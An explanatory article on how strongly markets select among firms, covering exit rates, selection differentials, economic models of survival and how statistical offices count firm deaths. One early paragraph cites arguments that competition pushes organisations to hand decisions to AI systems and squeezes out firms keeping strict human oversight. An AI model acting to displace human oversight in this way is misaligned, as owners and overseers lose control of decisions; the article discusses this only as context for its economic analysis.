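# How strongly markets select among firms: the evidence from firm deaths, turnover and corporate lifespans

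## The question and how selection strength is measured

Market selection is a change in the make-up of a population of firms that occurs because firms with some trait survive or grow more than firms without it. The idea comes from evolutionary biology. People often argue that this selection must be strong because firms die all the time and even very large companies eventually drop off the stock indices. They conclude that any unprofitable way of running a business will soon disappear.

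Dunne, Jensen and Roberts (2009), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the births and deaths of businesses, summarise a project in which researchers from 24 countries made their data comparable. In most of these countries, between 5% and 10% of firms disappeared in an average year, and new firms entered at a similar rate. Fewer than half of new firms survived through their seventh year. Surprisingly, countries with a reputation for rigid markets also had fairly high rates, and France's were similar to those of the United States and Canada. French markets may be harsher than people think, or the death rate may be a poor measure of harshness, because it counts the firms that disappear without identifying which ones they are.

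The strength of market selection also matters to people who study AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition pushes organisations to hand decisions over to AI systems, and that those who give way to the pressure will displace those who resist it, such as firms that insist on strict human oversight. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on how to tell one AI agent from another for legal purposes, relies on the same mechanism for corporations run by AI, and takes it as familiar that markets eliminate firms that fail to innovate. Both arguments concern what happens to principals, the people or bodies whose goals a firm or an AI system serves, usually its owners. An owner who resists the pressure has very little time if markets replace the principals of poorly adapted firms within a few years, but a good deal of room if the process takes generations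 or reaches only firms that were close to bankruptcy anyway.

### Firms, establishments and exits

A firm is a business under one ownership, and an establishment is one of its sites, such as a shop or a plant. Official US statistics make the same distinction. *About this Program*, the Census Bureau's guide to its annual series on business openings and closings, defines an establishment as a fixed physical location with economic activity, and a firm as all the establishments under the control of one corporate parent. When a chain shuts forty shops and keeps the rest, forty establishments die but the firm survives. A newly founded firm is an entrant, and a firm already in the market is an incumbent.

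A firm exits when it disappears from the data, whether through bankruptcy, voluntary closure or acquisition. Exit is therefore broader than failure, and it depends partly on how statisticians keep their records. The Census Bureau's *BDS Methodology* counts an establishment as an exit if it had employees in March of one year and none in March of the next, excluding the few that closed only temporarily. *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth* (Holm, 2014), a study of Danish firms, left out every firm with fewer than eight full-time workers, so a firm that shrank from eight to seven counted as an exit even though it was still trading.

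The exit rate, also called the hazard, is the share of firms alive at the start of a year that exit during it. If the rate is d and stays the same from year to year, a share (1 − d)^t of any group of firms is left after t years. The half-life is the time until half of the group has exited:

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d), or roughly 0.7 / d when d is small

A constant exit rate of 10% a year gives a half-life of 6.6 years, 5% gives 13.5 years and 2% gives 34 years. Real rates are not constant, as the seven-year figure suggests. For more than half of a group of new firms to be gone after seven years, their exit rate has to average at least 9.4% a year, which is near the top of the range that Dunne and colleagues give for firms of all ages. New firms therefore probably die faster than old ones in many of these countries.

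### The selection differential

Nothing so far involves a trait, and without one there is no selection to measure. The trait could be productivity, or the number of layers in the hierarchy, or the presence of a family with a controlling stake. The selection differential is the average of the trait among survivors minus its average among all firms before the exits. Write A for the average among all firms, V for the average among the survivors and X for the average among the firms that exit. Before the exits, the population is a mixture of the two groups:

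A = (1 − d)V + dX

Subtracting this from V gives

V − A = d(V − X)

so that

selection differential = exit rate × (average trait of survivors − average trait of exiting firms)

Selection on productivity can be strongest in the industry where the fewest firms exit. Consider three hypothetical industries, each with 1,000 firms and an average productivity of 100. In the first, 100 firms (10%) exit in one year, and they are 5 points less productive than the survivors (95.5 against 100.5), so the average rises by 0.5%. In the second, 100 firms also exit, but they are as productive on average as the survivors, so the average stays at 100. In the third, only 20 firms (2%) exit, but they are 50 points less productive than the survivors, so the average rises by 1%.

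The exit rate limits how strong selection can be, but does not by itself measure it. If 5% of firms exit each year and the gap between surviving and exiting firms cannot plausibly be wider than 40%, the differential cannot be more than 2% a year. The same exit rate is also compatible with any lower value, including zero and negative values. The differential is negative when the firms that disappear are the better ones, for instance because larger companies buy up the most promising, and exits then lower the average.

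A real gap between surviving and exiting firms can also mislead. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) illustrates this with a herd of reindeer. A wolverine that catches the slowest animals raises the herd's average speed. An avalanche may kill just as many, but whether it kills slow or fast animals depends on where they happen to be standing. Biologists call it sorting when some kinds survive more than others, and selection only when someone has traced the difference to its cause. Suppose a town loses its main employer and half the shops on the high street close. If shops in that town were less productive than shops elsewhere, the national data will contain a gap, even though low productivity did not close them and a better-run shop on the same street might well have closed too. The formula measures sorting, so showing selection on productivity requires separate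 evidence that productivity caused the difference in survival.

Hodgson and Knudsen add that selection need not mean improvement. For example, a dictator who shut down the most efficient firms would be selecting among firms in the same technical sense.

The result also depends on how much weight each firm gets. A simple head count gives a corner shop the same weight as a carmaker. That is reasonable for measuring how many owners the market replaces, but not for measuring what happens to the economy's productivity. If the firms that exit are small, a tenth of all firms can easily account for only a fiftieth of all jobs. With a 5% gap, the differential is then 0.1% instead of 0.5%. Holm's Danish data give an idea of how uneven the size distribution is. They leave out firms with fewer than eight workers and several industries for which he had no figures, but still cover more than 90% of private-sector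 employment in the 1990s.

### Growth as a second channel

Firms can shrink without closing. In an industry where half the workforce is in firms with a productivity of 110 and half is in firms with a productivity of 90, the average is 100. If the more productive firms add 5% more workers over a year and the less productive ones shed 5%, the more productive firms end up with 52.5% of the workforce and the average rises to 100.5. Without any firm closing, the gain is as large as the one from the 100 exits above.

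An equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology covers both channels at once. In the form that Holm uses for firms, it reads

change in average = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w Δz) / W

where z is a firm's productivity at the start, Δz is the change in it, w is the firm's size at the end of the period divided by its size at the start, and W is the same ratio for the whole population. Cov and E stand for the covariance and the mean, with each firm weighted by its size. The first term is selection. It is positive when firms that were more productive at the start go on to grow more than the rest. An exit is simply the extreme case of shrinking, with w equal to zero. If every surviving firm keeps its size, so that w is 1 for survivors and 0 for the others, the first term works out to d(V − X), the selection differential from before, with d now standing for the exiting firms' share of total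 size. (Holm's own tables have a separate line for exits. That line compares the exiting firms with the old average instead of with the survivors, and comes out smaller by a factor of 1 − d. At a 10% exit rate, 0.5% becomes 0.45%, and the remainder turns up in his line for growth.)

Most of the studies that Holm reviews find that this second channel, the shift of resources between firms, contributes rather little to productivity growth. Economists who simulate industries usually assume that it contributes a lot, because the efficient firm undercuts its rivals, or earns more and invests more, and so expands. One explanation Holm takes from earlier work is that the managers of a productive firm may have aims other than growth. The findings vary, though, with how size is measured and which period is studied. In US manufacturing from 1977 to 1982, such shifts accounted for 85% of the growth in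 labour productivity when the researchers measured the size of a plant in hours worked. The same team generally found little selection when they measured size by sales, or when they looked at ten-year periods. Long periods are a problem in themselves, because productivity in the first year only weakly predicts which firms will be growing in the ninth. Holm also finds tentative signs that selection is stronger at the bottom of the business cycle, so the choice of years can matter as well.

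His main result concerns the comparison group. Between 1992 and 2010, Danish employment moved from manufacturing, where machinery makes output per worker high, towards services, where it is low. If firms are compared with the national average, this shift looks like selection against productive firms, even if the better firms within each industry were growing faster. A sensible differential therefore compares firms with others in the same industry, so that it doesn't mix competition between firms with changes in what people buy.

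### Inheritance

A gain from selection lasts only as long as the selected trait does. Inheritance is the degree to which that trait is still present later, in the same firm or in firms that copy it. If a firm's productivity in any one year were pure luck, such as a large order or a broken machine, the unlucky firms would exit and the survivors' average would be 0.5% higher. But the next year's luck would erase that gain, so even a century of selection would not raise productivity.

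Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. Let h be the share of the accumulated gain that carries over from one year to the next, and let each year's exits add a differential S. The total gain then climbs towards S / (1 − h) and stops there. With a differential of 0.5% a year:

| Share carried over each year | Gain after ten years | Highest gain ever reached |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5% | no limit |
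| Nine tenths | 3.3% | 5% |
| Half | 1% | 1% |
| None | 0.5%, lost again within the year | 0.5% |

The evidence that firms' productivity persists is fairly reassuring. Holm cites several surveys that find large and lasting differences between firms, and none of them finds any indication that productivity is random. Other traits need separate evidence, because a policy that depends on one owner's convictions, for example, may end when the owner sells the firm or hands it to a successor, even if the firm survives.

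Entrants can cancel the gain from exit. In the first industry, 100 firms with an average productivity of 95.5 exited, which raised the industry average to 100.5. If 100 entrants that also average 95.5 replace them, the industry average falls back to 100. A tenth of all firms could die every year for decades, always less productive than the survivors, without the industry improving. We would expect roughly this pattern if most turnover consisted of inexperienced founders replacing other inexperienced founders who had just failed. For a gain to last, entrants have to be more like the survivors than like the firms they replace.

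The effect is easiest to see with a trait that a firm either has or lacks, where the share of firms with the trait replaces the average. Suppose half the firms in an industry are family-controlled, and that 12% of family firms exit each year, compared with 8% of the others. Although family firms' exit rate is 50% higher, their share of the survivors falls only from 50% to 48.9% in the first year. If entrants always have the same mix as the survivors, family firms take about 49 years to shrink to a tenth of the industry. If half of all entrants are family firms every year, the share settles at 40%, even though family firms continue to exit at the higher rate.

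Hodgson and Knudsen examine the same condition theoretically. Bankruptcy on its own only removes firms, a process they call subset selection. Each round of removal uses up some of the variety that the next round needs, so the process eventually stops unless there is also copying, with slight errors that produce new variants. Firms do copy in this sense, as when a head office opens another outlet from a template and so reproduces a set of routines. But they concede that researchers know little about which parts of an organisation are copied this way, or how accurately.

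### Selection and adaptation

Firms also adapt, and the second term in Price's equation, the one with Δz, measures this change within the same firm. Hodgson and Knudsen define selection as a change in the composition of the population while individual firms stay the same, and they treat innovation and learning as changes to the firms that leave the composition as it was. The average rises by 1% if 2% of firms exit with a 50% gap and no other firm changes, but it can rise just as much if no firm exits and every firm installs slightly better software. Separating selection from adaptation therefore requires following individual firms from year to year.

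The difference between selection and adaptation matters most for firms' owners. Selection moves business from some owners to others, while adaptation keeps the same owners but changes how they run their firms. An owner who sees a competitor fail and then copies more successful firms is under as much competitive pressure as anyone, yet adds nothing to the selection differential. A small differential therefore does not prove that competition is weak, because firms may adapt before they fail. It does count against the narrower claim that markets get their results by replacing one set of owners with another.

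The boundary between selection and adaptation also depends on the unit being studied. When a retail chain closes its ten worst shops, that is selection among establishments but adaptation by the firm. Holm warns about this in US research on plants, where some of the recorded selection will have been managers' decisions about their own sites.

The strength of selection can also be judged against adaptation, which is useful because a selection differential has no natural threshold for being strong. If the average of a trait moves by 2% a year because firms change their practices, and by 0.2% because some firms exit and others grow, it would be strange to call selection the main force. Fast adaptation can also weaken selection directly, since a trait that firms can pick up or drop within a year is a poor predictor of which firms will still exist in five years.

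### Filling in the formula

Testing whether frequent firm deaths imply strong selection requires values for the terms above. The trait comes first, because a differential has to be measured in a particular trait. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, writing in the early 1950s, took that trait to be profit. Next is the number of exits, which the US series counts annually from 1978 to 2023. These exits need sorting by kind, because a raw count combines bankruptcies with sales of thriving companies to larger ones. They also need sorting by type of firm, since a high exit rate among two-year-old restaurants implies little about established companies with thousands of staff.

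The next question is what the exits are linked to. Low productivity is the obvious candidate, but a firm may also fail because it charges too little or because demand for its product has collapsed. Finally, weak firms may survive because a government covers their losses, a bank extends their loans rather than writing them off, or an owner accepts a lower return. Where this is common, the gap between surviving and exiting firms narrows, and even a high exit rate can involve very little selection.

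## Deciding which trait survival should favour

Textbook theory assumes that firms set prices and output to maximise profit, and critics objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to work out how. Economists at Chicago replied that this hardly matters, because market forces favour the firms that act most like profit maximisers (Blume and Easley, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, 2008). If they were right, profit maximisation is the trait to put into the selection differential, and it should be more common among old firms than among new ones. Later models differ on which trait helps a firm survive, and in one of them a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail eventually.

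### Positive profit and maximum profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that nobody can follow the instruction "maximise profit" under uncertainty. Each choice has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One venture may have a higher average return and another a smaller chance of a large loss. An owner can prefer one of them, but nobody knows which is the most profitable until the results are in. Alchian therefore considered only results, not motives. Firms that realise a profit survive, and firms that make losses disappear. The profit only has to be positive, and a firm can achieve that by doing better than its actual competitors, even if all of them are badly run.

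Luck alone may explain why some firms survive. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might take them for good planners. He also borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as the players are level again. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years and, with heirs taking over the game, about a dozen after a thousand years. The pairs' exit rate falls steeply with age, although no pair is better at the game than another. Survival for a hundred years is therefore no evidence of a firm's skill unless we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

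In Alchian's account, an industry can change without any firm in it changing. Suppose wages rise and every employer says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs, so they are more likely to survive and the industry average shifts towards machinery. Imitation plays the part of heredity. Firms copy the habits that successful firms share, such as a customary mark-up, and some of their copying errors turn out to be improvements. On this view, survivors are firms that were good enough for their circumstances, and a fair number of them were lucky.

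In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) used the argument to defend the maximisation assumption. He argued that a business prospers and gains the resources to expand when its behaviour happens to match that of a rational, well-informed maximiser. A business that behaves otherwise loses resources and can carry on only with outside money. An Econlib essay notes that Friedman repeated Alchian's point about uncertainty in a footnote. But he judged theories by their predictions rather than by the realism of their assumptions, so it was enough if surviving firms acted as if they maximised.

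In Alchian's argument, firms can survive without maximising their returns. If the best possible owner could earn 10% on capital and the actual owners all earn between 2% and 6%, they all survive and none is a maximiser. Stephen Enke added in 1951 that active competition eventually leaves only the firms that have fully or almost fully optimised their position (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Competition would therefore remove the owners earning 2% only if rivals could undercut them. Enke excluded industries made up of isolated monopolies, where an owner could earn 2% indefinitely.

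### Objections from Penrose and Winter

The economist Edith Penrose criticised the analogy with evolution in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). Animals compete because they produce more offspring than their surroundings can feed. Firms do not reproduce this way, so their competition needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that people found and expand firms to make money. Alchian had tried to do without that motive, but if Penrose is right, his mechanism needs it to explain why firms compete. Penrose added that firms may deliberately change their surroundings instead of adapting to them. If so, some survivors will be firms that obtained a tariff or a licence, and their survival need not reflect how well they are run.

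Alchian could reply that he never denied that owners have purposes; he denied only that selection depends on their having the right ones. The problem of heredity is harder to answer. Blume and Easley, who have worked on market selection since the early 1980s, find the biological metaphor "simply opaque" about what corresponds to genetic transmission. Their own models leave out copying and track only how wealth moves.

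In studies published in 1964 and 1971, Sidney Winter asked what the selection argument requires. Firms' habits must persist, which is the condition of inheritance again, and profitable firms must expand. Some firms must also maximise profit from the start, since selection can only act on behaviour that firms already practise.

The argument holds in a simple case. In 1982, Winter and Richard Nelson built a model in which prices are fixed, all firms can use the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. Blume and Easley explain that the firms that maximise profit in this model grow fastest and come to dominate the market. If real industries worked like this, the firms that last would be those with the highest earnings.

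Much depends on the assumption that prices are fixed. Suppose a plant makes 100 units at a cost of $10 each and has overheads of $300, while a workshop makes 40 units at a cost of $12 each and has no overheads. At a price of $15, the plant earns $200 and the workshop earns $120. If the plant's owner reinvests in more plants and the extra output lowers the price to $12.50, each plant loses $50 while the workshop still earns $20. Nelson and Winter knew that market conditions could change the ranking of firms. Blume and Easley report their own 2002 result that once prices respond to the growth of firms, the process may never settle and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. A firm's survival would then depend partly on which other firms were in the market at the time.

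### Why maximising expected profit can end in ruin

Winter's firms grow by keeping their earnings, but investors put money into a firm to get money out. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, therefore define profit as the expected present value of everything the owner withdraws. They reject earnings as the measure because an owner who maximised the value of earnings alone would never pay anything out.

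In their model a firm has a stock of capital. Random earnings, which can be negative, flow into it and payouts flow out:

capital at time t = starting capital + earnings so far − payouts so far

The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Annual earnings have mean m and variance s. In the simplest version, the owner cannot influence earnings and decides only when to pay out.

To maximise expected profit, the owner pays out nothing while capital is below a single threshold, b*, and immediately pays out any capital above it. Each dollar kept in the firm insures against a run of losses, but adds less protection than the one before. Below b*, an extra dollar is worth more in the firm than in the owner's pocket. At b* the two values are equal, and above b* the dollar is worth more to the owner.

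This rule makes ruin certain. Capital never stays above b*, so the firm never gets more than a fixed distance away from zero. Each time it stands at b*, there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that losses will wipe it out before it gets back there. A firm that goes on taking that chance without end will eventually lose. If the owner instead pays out a constant amount w per year, with w smaller than m, the reserve tends to keep growing and the danger shrinks with it. Starting from capital y, the probability of never failing is

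1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

For a firm that earns an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million and an interest rate of 5%, Dutta and Radner's formulas put the threshold at about $8.4 million. A firm that starts there and follows the maximising rule fails after 121 years on average, and its expected payouts are worth $20 million today. If it instead pays out a steady $500,000 a year from the same starting capital, it has an 88% chance of lasting forever, but its expected payouts are worth only $9.4 million. At $900,000 a year, the figures are 34% and $14.2 million. In this model, making the firm safer greatly reduces the value of its payouts, so an owner who cares only about expected profit rationally chooses little safety.

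The result also holds when the owner can choose among projects, provided returns diminish as the firm grows. When capital is close to zero, the profit maximiser picks the same projects as someone who cared only about survival. At the threshold, he picks the project with the highest average return, even if it is very risky.

The cautious owner can raise money even though he could pay investors more, as long as first-rate projects are scarce. If there were enough of them to absorb all the available capital, every firm would have to offer the highest return that anyone can achieve, and investors would refuse him. Dutta and Radner think it more realistic that projects differ in quality. The weakest project that still attracts funds then determines the market return, and the owner of a better one can pay that return and have money left over. In their example, he pays investors the market return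 and leaves his own share in the firm as an extra reserve, which gives the firm a chance of surviving forever.

New entrants do not change the outcome. If maximisers and cautious owners both enter every year, the number of maximisers levels off once failures match entries, while the firms that will never fail accumulate. The maximisers' share of all firms therefore tends to zero, though perhaps very slowly. Suppose 100 maximisers with an expected life of 121 years enter each year, along with ten firms that will never fail. The maximisers level off at about 12,100, and the permanent firms take 1,210 years to reach that number. At an interest rate of 10%, owners are less willing to leave money in the firm, so the threshold drops to $5.7 million and the maximisers' expected life to about 28 years. The permanent firms then catch up in about 275 years, which is still longer than most industries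 have existed.

Dutta and Radner also leave out takeovers. A firm with far more capital than it needs is an obvious target, and they accept that the threat of a takeover could restrain hoarding, at least where takeovers are not too costly. Their result also fails if competitors can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, though any delay in copying restores it. The model predicts that old firms will hold larger reserves and pay out less than would be best for their investors, and that some of the firms that exit will have been good businesses with a run of bad years. Giving up profit protects an owner only if the money stays in the firm, so an owner who spends the same surplus on a private cause gets no protection.

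### Accurate beliefs and patience

A firm's survival also depends on its investors' judgement. According to Blume and Easley, no firm that fails to maximise profit would get capital if investors had correct expectations and markets were complete, meaning that people could trade claims on every possible future event. If some investors have wrong expectations, such firms can get funding, and their survival then depends on whether those investors keep their wealth.

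Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, starts from Blume and Easley's 1992 result. If all traders have the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes eventually hold all the wealth. The logarithm matters because wealth compounds, so a trader's long-run share depends on its average growth rate, not its average gain.

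In a hypothetical market, six years out of ten are wet, and traders split their savings between a claim that pays in wet years and one that pays in dry years. Anna puts 60% on wet, matching the true odds, and Ben puts 80% on it. In a wet year, the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's changes by a factor of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and in a dry year by 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The typical yearly factor is 0.75^0.6 × 2^0.4, or about 1.11, so Anna gains about 11% a year on Ben and ends up with nearly all the wealth. But if Anna saves only 80% of her wealth each year and Ben saves 95%, the factor falls to about 0.94, and Ben ends up with nearly all the wealth despite his mistaken beliefs.

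Sandroni lets traders choose how much to save. He finds that among traders who discount the future at the same rate, those who make accurate predictions prosper most and the market drives out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend this result to a much wider range of complete markets and show that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who vanishes. Traders sell their claims on futures they consider impossible and buy more claims on the futures they expect, so those who are wrong have sold their claims on what actually happens. Attitudes to risk do not affect survival here, and neither do other preferences about consumption, as long as they do not change how much traders value the future. Among traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the market favours those who started by considering fewer possibilities, provided that these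 included the truth.

Blume and Easley showed in a further paper that, even in complete markets, the survival conditions in all this work are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still vanish. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* raises another problem in these markets. When only the most accurate trader is left, the market loses the accuracy it could have gained from balancing out traders' opposite errors.

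In incomplete markets the main result can fail. Suppose some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. In a complete market, a well-informed trader could sell them claims on the outcomes they overrate. Without such claims, she may sensibly decide that saving isn't worthwhile at these prices and consume more now. Blume and Easley show that she can then disappear from the market because she saves too little, even though this was her best option.

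Most business owners are in this second situation. A restaurant owner, for example, cannot buy a claim that pays out if local people stop liking the restaurant. Selection for accurate beliefs is therefore likely to be strongest in large financial markets, where old fortunes should belong to people who were both patient and well informed. Among owner-run firms, saving heavily could make up for mediocre judgement for a long time. This fits rather well with the large reserves of Dutta and Radner's survivors, although the mechanism is different.

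### Hurting rivals more than oneself

A trader in these models is too small to gain by harming another. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers firms whose market power lets them affect their competitors' profits. Such a firm may give up some of its own profit, which reduces its chance of survival, but it can still outlast its competitors if they lose even more. Schaffer calls this behaviour spiteful.

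Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of $100 minus their total output, and each unit costs $10 to make. If each makes 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900, and neither can earn more as long as the other stays at 30. If one of them raises its output to 40, the price falls to $30, its own profit drops to $800 and its rival's drops to $600. If the market then removes the less profitable firm, the firm that raised its output survives, even though doing so reduced its profit by $100.

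We therefore expect some survivors in concentrated industries to produce more and charge less than a profit maximiser would. In an industry with thousands of small firms, ten extra units would hardly move the price, so a firm that gave up profit to produce them would barely hurt its rivals. Schaffer's result also matters less where every firm is comfortably profitable, because a firm that can pay its bills does not close just because a rival earns more.

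The table gives the trait that survival rewards in each model.

| Model | Main conditions | Trait that survival rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian | Uncertain results | Positive profit, whether from skill, imitation or luck |
| Friedman | Strong competition | Acting as if maximising profit |
| Winter, with Nelson | Lasting habits, reinvested earnings, fixed prices, maximisers present | The highest earnings |
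| Blume and Easley, 2002 | Reinvested earnings, prices that respond to firms' growth | No fixed trait, as inefficient firms can win |
| Dutta and Radner | Random earnings, bankruptcy, projects of differing quality | Keeping a larger reserve than maximises expected profit |
| Sandroni; Blume and Easley, 2006 | Complete markets, equal discounting of the future | Accurate beliefs |
| Blume and Easley, 2006 | Incomplete markets | Sometimes a high saving rate, even with wrong beliefs |
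| Schaffer | Market power | Profit relative to rivals |

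## Counting firm deaths

In most of the models above, failure is a definite event, such as a firm's capital reaching zero. Official statisticians rarely see such an event, so they compare a list of employers with an earlier list and look for businesses that have dropped off. They have to choose which businesses belong on the list and how long one must be missing before they call it dead. In the United States, these choices can move the measured death rate for a single quarter from 0.7% to 3.3%.

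### What the statistical offices call a death

The Census Bureau's annual Business Dynamics Statistics (BDS) cover almost all private employers outside farming and compare one March with the next. Under the Bureau's *BDS FAQ*, a firm dies when it and all its establishments stop operating. A company that disappears because another one buys it does not count as a death. The figures take about two years to appear, and the edition announced in the Bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025) ends in 2023.

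The other US series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), is quarterly and draws on the reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. An establishment counts as closed if it had staff in the last month of one quarter and none in the last month of the next. It counts as dead only if it has no staff for four quarters in a row, so figures for deaths appear three quarters later than those for closures. The October 2026 release gives closures up to March 2026 but deaths only up to June 2025.

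Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, counts enterprises rather than their sites. It records a death when an enterprise dissolves without the involvement of any other enterprise, so it excludes mergers, takeovers and break-ups. It also excludes enterprises that start up again within two years. Eurostat publishes separate death rates for all enterprises and for those with at least one employee. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) identifies deaths by looking for businesses that are no longer active on its register, which covers firms registered for VAT or payroll tax. Because VAT registration is enough, the British figures include many businesses without employees.

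The US and Eurostat counts of firm deaths exclude owners who sell to a competitor, even though these owners leave the market just as those who go bankrupt do. The death rates therefore understate how common exit is.

### From a count to a half-life

Turning a count of deaths into a rate is harder than it looks, because businesses also move in and out of the statistics without opening or closing. An establishment may, for example, switch to an industry that the series does not cover. The Census Bureau therefore advises against dividing exits by the published totals. It works backwards to a comparable figure for the earlier year:

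earlier count = current count + exits − entrants

exit rate = exits / average of the earlier and current counts

Suppose the published totals are 1,000 establishments last year and 1,080 this year, with 100 entrants and 90 exits. The other 70 added establishments already existed but have only now come into scope, so the comparable count for last year is 1,070. Dividing the 90 exits by the average of 1,070 and 1,080 gives an exit rate of 8.4%. Using the published totals would give 8.7%.

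A rate of 8% a year, near the middle of the range that Dunne and colleagues found, gives a half-life of 0.693 / 0.0834, or 8.3 years. In the quarterly US data, 310,000 establishments died in the three months to June 2025, or 3.3% of the total. At that rate, 12.6% of a group of establishments would die within a year, and the half-life would be 5.2 years. The quarterly figure is higher partly because it includes establishments that open and die between one March and the next, which the annual series never records.

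### Four choices that change the rate

The first choice in counting deaths is whether to count firms or establishments, the individual sites where firms operate. In the June 2025 quarter, closing establishments accounted for 1.2% of US private-sector jobs, while closing firms accounted for 0.8%. About a third of the jobs at closing establishments therefore belonged to firms that stayed open. The figure for firms is the relevant one for judging whether markets replace owners.

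Businesses without employees are harder to account for. Both US series leave out the self-employed, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics also excludes 2.4 million records of establishments with no staff, compared with the 9.5 million it includes. Adding those records would have lowered the quarterly death rate from 3.3% to 2.6% if none of the establishments had died, and raised it to 3.9% if they had died twice as often as the rest. A plumber's business also counts as dead in the US data if he lets his only assistant go and carries on alone, much like the Danish firms that shrank below Holm's cut-off.

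Temporary closures affect the count of deaths most in a crisis. In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic shut much of the economy, establishments with 2.9 million jobs closed. Permanent deaths accounted for only 1.15 million of those jobs, and the other 60% or so were in establishments that had staff again within a year. The gap between closures and permanent deaths is large even in a normal quarter.

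The last choice, whether to count businesses or jobs, has the biggest effect. The table gives US rates for the three months to June 2025.

| What the rate covers | Number | Rate for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent establishment deaths, by number | 310,000 establishments | 3.3% |
| Establishment closures, including temporary ones, by jobs | 1,546,000 jobs | 1.2% |
| Firm closures, including temporary ones, by jobs | 1,006,000 jobs | 0.8% |
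| Permanent establishment deaths, by jobs | 923,000 jobs | 0.7% |

### Why so few jobs are in dying businesses

The two rates for permanent deaths differ because dying establishments are small:

job-weighted exit rate = exit rate by number × (average size of exiting establishments / average size of all establishments)

The establishments that died had three employees on average, compared with about 14 for all establishments. Weighting by jobs therefore lowers the quarterly death rate from 3.3% to 0.7% (3.3% × 3/14) and raises the half-life from 5.2 years to about 25. With a productivity gap of 5% between surviving and dying establishments, the selection differential is about 0.6% a year if every establishment counts equally and 0.14% if they are weighted by jobs.

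Few of the jobs recorded as lost to firm closures are in large firms. In the first quarter of 2026, closing firms shed 966,000 jobs, of which 937,000 were in the size class from 1 to 49 employees and only 3,000 in the class of 250 or more. These figures somewhat understate the losses from large closures, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides a firm's losses among all the size classes it passes through as it shrinks. If a firm with 1,000 employees closed, 751 of the lost jobs would be counted in the top class and 249 in the lower ones. Even so, four closures of that size would account for the 3,000 jobs in the top class.

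Over the year to March 2026, closures eliminated about 0.02% of the jobs in the top class. At that rate, closures would take nearly 3,000 years to eliminate half of those jobs. Large companies do not last that long, but they rarely close in one step because they shrink first or another company buys them. Nearly all the 1.6 million jobs that disappeared from the top class in the first quarter of 2026 were at firms that stayed open.

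The low closure rate of large firms limits how much closures can select among organisations that control a lot of capital. Even if closing firms were 50% less productive than the survivors, a closure rate of 0.02% would raise average productivity among large firms by only 0.01% a year. Any strong selection among such firms must therefore come from growth and shrinkage or from changes of ownership. Jobs are an imperfect measure of capital, since an investment company may control billions with a dozen staff. But the industries with the most equipment per worker also tend to have low closure rates. In the first quarter of 2026, closing establishments accounted for 0.3% of jobs in utilities and 0.4% in manufacturing, compared with 1.5% in construction and in leisure and hospitality.

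### Following one group of businesses

Survival records show how far business exit rates are from constant. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*, 102,360 of that group's original 569,000 or so establishments were left in March 2017.

The group's exit rate averaged 8.7% a year over the first 15 years and 4.3% over the next eight. At the early rate, half of the group's 2009 survivors would have closed in under eight years, but about 70% were still open in 2017. The higher exit rate among young businesses is a stable pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds similar survival curves whatever year businesses opened, although health care businesses last much longer than construction businesses.

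Employment in the 1994 group fell far more slowly than the number of establishments. Issues in Labor Statistics (2010) reported that 26% of the establishments were left by 2009, but they employed 62% as many people as the whole group had at the start. In 2017 the figures were 18% and 56%. Average employment per establishment had risen from about seven to nearly 23, partly because survivors grew and partly because the smallest establishments closed early.

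As a result, old workplaces employ a great many people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *43.9 percent of private employment in business establishments at least 25 years* (2019) put the share of jobs in workplaces less than a year old at 2.5% in March 2018, and at 0.7% in manufacturing.

### How errors show up in the data

A reorganisation can cause a firm to be recorded as dead even though the same people go on doing the same work. If a company changes its legal form and gets a new tax number, the records show a death and a birth in the same quarter unless someone links the old and new numbers. Matching spikes in births and deaths, with little change in total employment, are a sign of this problem.

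The risk of recording continuing businesses as deaths is considerable because there are so many of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics matches 95% to 97% of them by identification number. For the rest, it uses records of ownership changes, then similar names, addresses and phone numbers, and finally an analyst's judgement. With 9.5 million establishments, these other methods have to match roughly 300,000 to 450,000 cases each quarter, about as many as all recorded deaths. If they missed another 30,000, one recorded death in ten would be false.

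Reused numbers cause the opposite error. If a new owner takes over a failed café's account, a real death and a real birth both go unrecorded, and the only trace may be a sudden jump in staff or a new industry code. The Census Bureau guards against false births by giving a new firm the age of its oldest establishment. A company set up to take over a 20-year-old factory therefore enters the data as a 20-year-old firm instead of a startup.

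Another mistake is to add up regional figures, which can count the same firm death more than once. The Census files list a chain with shops in five states as a firm in each of them, so its failure adds five firm deaths to the state tables but only one to the national table.

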